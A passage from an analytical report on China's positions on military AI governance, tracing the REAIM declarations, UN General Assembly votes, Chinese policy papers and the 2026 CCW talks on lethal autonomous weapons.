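The point about early movers is more convincing. Testing every system for each use takes data, test ranges and experienced engineers, and an army that has worked with AI for ten years has more of them than one that is just beginning. States recognise "existing asymmetries" in the declaration and call for help to developing countries, but they set up no fund or programme to provide it. The argument is much weaker for China, which Li described at the summit as a major AI power.

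The remark about catching up is the most revealing, because Chinese officials do not usually put it that way. Wanting to catch up is compatible with Li's call for other countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", but it is harder to reconcile with China's 2021 request for self-restraint in military AI research. Jin writes for a Party newspaper, so the account probably contains nothing that officials would find embarrassing. But the reasons are one journalist's interpretation, and Geopolitechs' summary cites no official as the source of any of them.

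### What the American absence changes

China did not endorse the A Coruña declaration, although the text left out several parts of the Seoul blueprint that China might have objected to. The United States did not endorse it either, and two months earlier it had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI. This suggests that US leadership was not China's only reason for avoiding such declarations.

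| Possible obstacle in the Seoul blueprint | In the A Coruña declaration |
|---|---|
| A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons | No mention of nuclear weapons |
| The US-led Political Declaration in a list of related initiatives | Only UN work and the report of REAIM's own Global Commission |
| Controls to keep military AI from "irresponsible actors" | Protection of data against tampering, including by terrorist groups |
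| No renunciation of absolute military advantage | Still none |
| No leading role for the UN | Still none |

American leadership therefore cannot explain China's decision in February 2026, though it remains a good explanation for China's absence from the Political Declaration. China may still avoid texts led by Western countries in general. Spain, like its co-hosts, is an American ally, and Jin complained about Western rather than American dominance. China's endorsement in The Hague is evidence against this broader explanation, as is the example of Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China and evidently did not regard the A Coruña text as a Western project to be avoided.

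The declaration's links to the Seoul Blueprint may have mattered more to Beijing than who supported the text. In paragraph 7 the states build on the Blueprint and call for steps to put its principles into practice, and in paragraph 26 they invite governments to promote those principles to their own industries. By endorsing the declaration, China would have helped to promote a document it had declined to endorse seventeen months earlier. It would also have indirectly accepted the Blueprint's nuclear sentence and its mention of the Political Declaration, both of which the new text omits. No Chinese official has given this as a reason, and it cannot explain the American decision, because the United States had endorsed the Blueprint.

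The United States' decision not to endorse the declaration may also have made it easier for China to stay out. Many headlines after the Seoul summit singled out China, but after A Coruña they named the United States as well. If China worries about accepting limits that the United States does not, it also had less reason to endorse a text that the United States had declined.

In an RSIS commentary, the analysts Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu explain why the nuclear sentence disappeared. The Global Commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu find the omission of this recommendation unsurprising because nuclear-armed states want no conditions on their arsenals. They add that every nuclear-armed state voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems or abstained. China was not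 among the nine that voted against, so it must have abstained. The analysts' explanation is incomplete, however, because four nuclear-armed states had accepted a non-binding sentence on the subject in Seoul.

### Why other governments held back

Several delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. In the weeks before the summit, Europeans had worried that the United States might annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Governments that depend on American protection had a reason not to sign a text that the United States had declined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which border Russia, were not on Spain's list in July. This fits the delegates' explanation, but the list does not include reasons or show which governments attended.

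Ruben Brekelmans, defence minister of the Netherlands, which endorsed the declaration, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. He said that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. She did not name them, so her remark is not evidence about China in particular. It does suggest that Jin's complaint about vagueness was less widely shared, since the governments she described had the opposite concern. The text gives her explanation some support because it includes advice on procurement, audit trails and rules of engagement.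 A foreign ministry would have to consult the armed forces before accepting such advice, but it can accept a principle on its own authority.

Delay probably contributed too. Harjani and Liu write that governments seem to have lost some momentum while the summit was postponed. Ten more governments endorsed the declaration after the summit, which suggests that some needed more time, but those ten make up less than half of the gap between 35 endorsements and Seoul's 61.

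Other observers thought the General Assembly's new work on military AI had drawn governments away from REAIM. Harjani and Liu call this misleading because REAIM's two founders also sponsored the Assembly's two resolutions. But other governments may not use the two forums as the sponsors intended, and a state that prefers the UN, as China does, can still decline to endorse the summit's text.

The summit ended without an announcement of a fourth summit. Harjani and Liu suggest that a future summit should move away from outcome documents and work on putting limits into practice. China could attend such a summit without having to decide whether to endorse a document.

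## China's statements and votes at the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

China has said in The Hague, after the Seoul summit and in several of its own papers that states should make rules for military AI through the UN. In the General Assembly, it has supported a resolution on military AI in general but abstained on resolutions about autonomous weapons, the subject of its most detailed proposals.

### Votes in the General Assembly

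| Text | Subject | Date | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 | Autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | Abstained |
| Resolution 79/62 | Autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | Not confirmed |
| Resolution 79/239 | Military AI | 24 December 2024 | Not confirmed |
| Resolution 80/57 | Autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Resolution 80/58 | Military AI | 1 December 2025 | In favour |
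| First Committee text of 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 29 October 2026 | Abstained |

The totals for the three unconfirmed votes do not show how China voted. The three confirmed votes include the first and the latest on autonomous weapons, so the two subjects can still be compared.

The 2026 text called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, gives the vote as 163 in favour, five against and nine abstaining. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while China abstained, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia, among others. China withheld its support even though every member state has a vote in the Assembly and the sponsors could not be accused of excluding anyone, so it evidently does not back a text just because it comes from the UN.

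China's vote for Resolution 80/58 is the best evidence that the forum affects which texts China supports. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution and also co-hosted the summits in Seoul and A Coruña, whose texts China did not endorse. The A Coruña summit took place only two months after the vote. The subject was the same and the main difference was the forum, but the wording also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

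Rivalry with the United States explains less of China's voting. The United States opposed both Resolution 80/58 and the 2026 text on autonomous weapons, but China supported the first and abstained on the second.

China's abstentions did not change the results, because the yearly texts on autonomous weapons pass easily. Stop Killer Robots counted 161 First Committee votes for the 2024 text and 156 for the 2025 one. By abstaining, China stayed out of the group the ICRC cited three weeks after the 2026 vote, when it urged governments to "deliver on the call by 163 states" for an instrument, as Anews reported. A vote against would have put China beside Russia and the United States. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As evidence, she says in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío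 de regular los "robots asesinos"* that Beijing declares itself in favour of a binding instrument once conditions have matured.

### Control, responsibility and dignity under one heading

In Resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its response in April 2025. The second of the response's five principles, the "people-centered approach", covers human responsibility, human control of "relevant weapon systems", and respect for human dignity and human rights. In 2021, China had placed its requests concerning people under separate headings.

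| Element | Position paper, 2021 | Submission, April 2025 | White paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control" | The same clause | "All relevant weapons systems", "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| Stopping a weapon | Efforts to ensure human suspension "at any time" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contact between people and machine | "Necessary" interaction throughout a weapon's life | Nothing | Nothing |
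| Responsibility | Humans bear final responsibility; an accountability mechanism | Humans bear final responsibility | Humans bear ultimate responsibility |
| What AI should respect | People's well-being | Human dignity, human rights and humanity's common values | Humanity's well-being |

China's 2025 wording on weapons is looser than its 2021 wording. In 2021 China demanded that suspension be possible at any time, so a critic of an anti-ship missile without a data link could ask how anyone would suspend its attack. The 2025 submission drops that demand, which leaves the critic only the control clause, and a navy could reply that the commander exercised control by choosing the area and the target profiles. The submission also omits human-machine interaction over a weapon's whole life, so it no longer indicates when control has to begin or end.

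The heading loosens the control requirement in a second way. In 2021, control was listed with reliability and data protection as a technical property that a weapon either had or lacked. The heading groups control with responsibility and dignity in one broad approach, so a government can claim to follow that approach because an officer will be held responsible for a missile, even if nobody could have called it back.

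Dignity and human rights, by contrast, could apply to software as well as to weapons. If an officer approves attacks on a list of fifty houses in ten minutes, people are in control and a person is responsible, but one could argue that such haste does not respect the dignity of the people who live there. Campaigners go further and object to any machine that selects people by matching them to a profile, which Stop Killer Robots calls "digital dehumanisation". China does not draw that conclusion or explain what respect for dignity would require of an army.

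The omission of the suspension clause from China's submission to the Secretary-General may mean little. The submission is short and cites the 2021 paper as the source of its recommendations, so China has not withdrawn the older wording. Ten months later, in A Coruña, its delegate again said that relevant weapon systems should "always" remain under human control. But the submission contains only the general principle, so anyone who wants to hold China to a strict standard has to quote the 2021 paper.

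In the submission, China also proposed a system of tests based on levels of risk, more cooperation between governments, and guidelines to ensure that AI does not become a tool for invasion or hegemony. Each country would write its laws and ethical rules according to its own "national conditions", as in the 2022 paper on autonomous weapons. China offered "further exchanges" on what people-centered military AI means, which suggests that it regards the concept as unfinished.

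Chinese diplomats use the phrase "people-centered" loosely. In the First Committee in October 2025, their delegation advocated a "people-centered and action-oriented approach" to conventional arms control, which it described as sharing experience, equipment and technology with countries that need help. On military AI, the delegation asked states to show restraint in developing weapons and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", but it did not mention human control.

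### The white paper and "certain country blocs"

On 27 November 2025, four days before the Assembly's votes on military AI and autonomous weapons, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). This white paper is a formal statement of policy by the whole government, so it carries more weight than a ministry's submission. Most of it concerns nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, space and cyberspace, but it includes a short part on military AI.

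The control clause now covers "all" relevant weapon systems, and for the first time in these documents China adds a purpose, "to prevent unauthorized actions". A loitering munition acts without authority if it attacks before anyone gives the order or leaves its assigned area, but not if it mistakes a tractor for a tank after an officer has ordered the launch. On this reading, control protects a commander's authority over his own weapons at least as much as it protects civilians. The same white paper's passage on nuclear forces reflects a similar concern, describing strict measures against "unauthorized or accidental launch" and a highly centralised command. China also addresses the protection of civilians, since the sentence after the control clause demands compliance with humanitarian law.

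China also says that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. Mao Zedong made a similar argument in 1938. The idea is about how armies win and does not specify when an operator should intervene.

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China had claimed an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, with no exception for military use. In the white paper, it instead asks for the right to develop and use technologies "for peaceful purposes". That is easier to defend to governments that restrict chips because armies use them, although those governments would still ask how anyone can tell peaceful use from military use. China also pledges in the white paper not to enter an AI arms race and says it will build up its forces in line with global military trends. Li Chijiang repeated both statements in A Coruña two months later.

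China writes that "discriminatory and exclusive rules, standards, and codes of conduct" made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms, much less be an excuse for sanctioning other nations. It does not identify the rules or the blocs. The statement comes at the start of the chapter on emerging fields, before the parts on space, cyberspace and AI, and applies to all three.

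Among the texts on military AI, the Political Declaration is the most likely target of China's complaint. But the Declaration is at least as open to other countries as it was when China complained of "exclusive groups" in 2023, and it contains no sanctions. The REAIM texts fit even less well, since China took part in all three summits. The complaint about sanctions makes more sense as a reference to export controls. This sentence is the closest China comes to giving an official reason for not endorsing the Declaration, but the link between the two is an inference.

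The claim that such rules cannot replace universal ones is legally correct but largely irrelevant. The Declaration states that it is "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere, and apart from humanitarian law and other general obligations, there were no universal rules on military AI for it to replace. China has a better argument about later negotiations. A practice that fifty armies already follow is a likely starting point for any UN text, and governments that had no part in shaping it would then have to argue against something established.

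China's conduct is fairly consistent with its complaint. The white paper describes how China and Russia drafted a treaty against weapons in space, and how they and other partners drafted a code of conduct for information security. In each case a few governments wrote the text, then submitted it to a wider body for discussion. The Netherlands and South Korea did something similar when they took military AI from their summits to the General Assembly, and China voted for their second resolution.

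China asks for less on military AI than on other weapons. It wants a legally binding treaty for space and has helped to write one. It also wants a binding protocol for biological weapons, with "an effective verification mechanism". For military AI it asks only for a "governance framework based on broad consensus", and it has not published a draft treaty on autonomous weapons, although it first called for a protocol in 2016.

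### A treaty "when the conditions are mature"

The *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, may help explain China's abstentions on autonomous weapons. The delegation told the First Committee that the CCW was "the most appropriate forum" for LAWS. It supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states first to agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of regulation. The Assembly had already used one of its resolutions to hold consultations in New York, outside the CCW, and in 2026 it called for negotiations. The delegation was not explaining a particular vote, so the link to the abstentions is a plausible inference.

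China prefers the CCW as the forum for negotiations and sets a condition on when they should begin. A state can hold either position without the other. Austria, for example, wanted negotiations in the CCW to begin at once in 2026, while another state could think negotiations premature in any forum. China's condition on timing does more to slow a treaty than its preference for the CCW.

Chinese officials attach similar conditions to other treaties. In the white paper, China calls for all nuclear-armed states to join disarmament negotiations "when conditions are ripe", and for states to write new legal instruments for cyberspace when conditions permit. The nuclear condition is fairly clear, because China wants the two largest arsenals to shrink first. For LAWS, the condition is agreement on what the weapons are and which of them to regulate.

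There is a sensible argument for agreeing on a definition before negotiating a ban, since otherwise one government may find that it is giving up missile defences while another gives up nothing. But China did not always insist on that order. It proposed its 2018 ban on use when the GGE was nowhere near a definition, although that ban would have covered almost nothing. The condition became important once other governments were proposing wider prohibitions.

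In a forum that works by consensus, any party can stop the others by saying that conditions are not yet mature. In its working paper of November 2025, China asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible" and supported the GGE "in accordance with its mandate". That mandate covered the elements of an instrument but left its legal nature open, so asking for quick progress within it did not bring a treaty any closer.

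### What consensus protects

Human rights organisations blame the consensus rule for the CCW's slow progress. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle attributes years of stalemate largely to "some states weaponizing" the rule against meaningful progress. Sri Lanka told the other parties in September 2026 that consensus should not be an obstacle. A Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine says the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which overlooks a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. That protocol mostly deals with clearing up after weapons have been used, however, and the last one to ban a weapon outright was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

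The usual reply is that a treaty without the major military powers would achieve little. The American delegate said in September 2026 that the CCW has the expertise and "all of the key countries that are needed". Russia called the convention the best possible platform and said that discussing LAWS elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain considers it "uniquely suited" to the work. China therefore shares its preference for this forum with other states that have large weapons programmes, despite their other disagreements.

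China, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but more than 150 other states did and gave up the weapon. This shows that such a treaty can work without the major powers. But it is vulnerable when one of them threatens its members. Some European members have recently withdrawn over Russian threats, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report of March 2026.

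The reply is probably stronger for autonomous weapons, because the states that would stay out are also the ones developing the most advanced systems. But a treaty could bind armies that buy such weapons, and a ban on transfers would shrink the market for them. The reply also depends on the major powers eventually accepting something worthwhile in the CCW. In September 2026 they accepted a text only after the American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending it. According to RBC-Ukraine, the amendments included removing a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

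China has not had to use its veto openly. In 2026 Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda, and Russia and the United States took most of the blame for weakening the GGE's text. A government can safely promise to support a protocol in due course if it expects another government to block one. No Chinese official has described China's policy this way, and the public record would look much the same if the promise were sincere. Telling the two apart would require a draft protocol that Russia and the United States accepted.

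### The last sessions of the expert group

The GGE met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, on dates the parties had set the previous November (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). The delegates worked from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025, which described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The draft's opening sentence stated that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

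In March the delegates were still discussing the compromise phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in The Straits Times that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument. He also warned that if the parties could not agree, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere. China wants the subject to stay in the CCW, so it would have had a reason to help the group succeed.

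Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, discussed the GGE with students at the University of Geneva in April. According to the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, he called for a people-centered approach, a leading role for the UN, and a fair framework built on thorough consultation and consensus. The article does not cover what China wanted in the draft.

The report that the group adopted in September characterises LAWS and requires human control. In den Bosch later told the parties that it also contains measures on accountability and measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its use and effects can be understood. This is close to much of what China has asked for since 2021. However, the agreement commits some states to little, as a United Nations transcript of one of the last meetings shows. Turkey's delegate said that the references to control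 and human judgment did not create new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed treating the text as a step towards a binding instrument. China did not speak in that part of the meeting, so it recorded no understanding of its own there.

Three days after the session ended, the parties met to prepare for the Review Conference, and their statements help in comparing China's position with those of other parties. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) includes an automatic transcript of the first day, and another United Nations transcript covers the debate on LAWS the next day.

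| State | What it wanted the conference to decide |
|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate", reached by consensus |
| France | A mandate to discuss a future instrument |
| Russia | A group that remains "a forum for discussions", without new restrictions |
| United States | A mandate that builds on the GGE's report |

Unlike Russia, China said that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies, and it hoped for "a commonly acceptable plan of work". On the second day it spoke of "consensus-based negotiations", meaning negotiations over the next mandate rather than treaty talks. It did not name a deadline or a legal form. Shortly before, Austria had warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing.

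### The Seventh Review Conference

By November, positions on new rules were far apart. In early September, according to Excélsior, Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African countries, had called for binding rules. In October the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted binding rules within one year.

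The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled within hours. Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. In September it had accepted non-governmental observers at the preparatory meeting, on condition that they kept to their own fields and did not accuse any party to the convention. Delegates spent the rest of the day in informal consultations.

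Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol and wanted to finish them within a year. According to RBC-Ukraine, more than a hundred states pressed for new law, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks and that the American delegation had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The parties settled on the two-year mandate to draw up an instrument. The experts must work by consensus and will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

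WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes Stop Killer Robots, which called the agreement a "watered-down mandate". The mandate was close to what China's delegates had requested in September. The work stays in the CCW, consensus applies, and no government has committed itself to a treaty. China had also asked the parties for a comprehensive review of how states carry out the convention, but it did not get one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disputes had prevented the review.

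It is less certain what China said during the week. RBC-Ukraine, again citing The Guardian, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or expressed readiness to support one, along with Ukraine, Iran, European countries and members of NATO. China and Iran had both abstained three weeks earlier on a resolution calling for negotiations. The same article describes four NATO members as opposed to binding law, so the list is imprecise. It could easily have included China because a delegate repeated the country's existing position that it supports a treaty when conditions are mature.

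The new mandate makes it harder for China to repeat its October 2025 position that states should agree on a characterisation and on scope before any treaty negotiations. The GGE has since adopted a characterisation, which China welcomed with the rest of the report, though Turkey regards it as merely descriptive. States have not agreed on scope, meaning which of the weapons described to ban. China's answer on scope is still its 2018 list of five characteristics, and the experts have until 2028 to find out whether it would accept a longer list.
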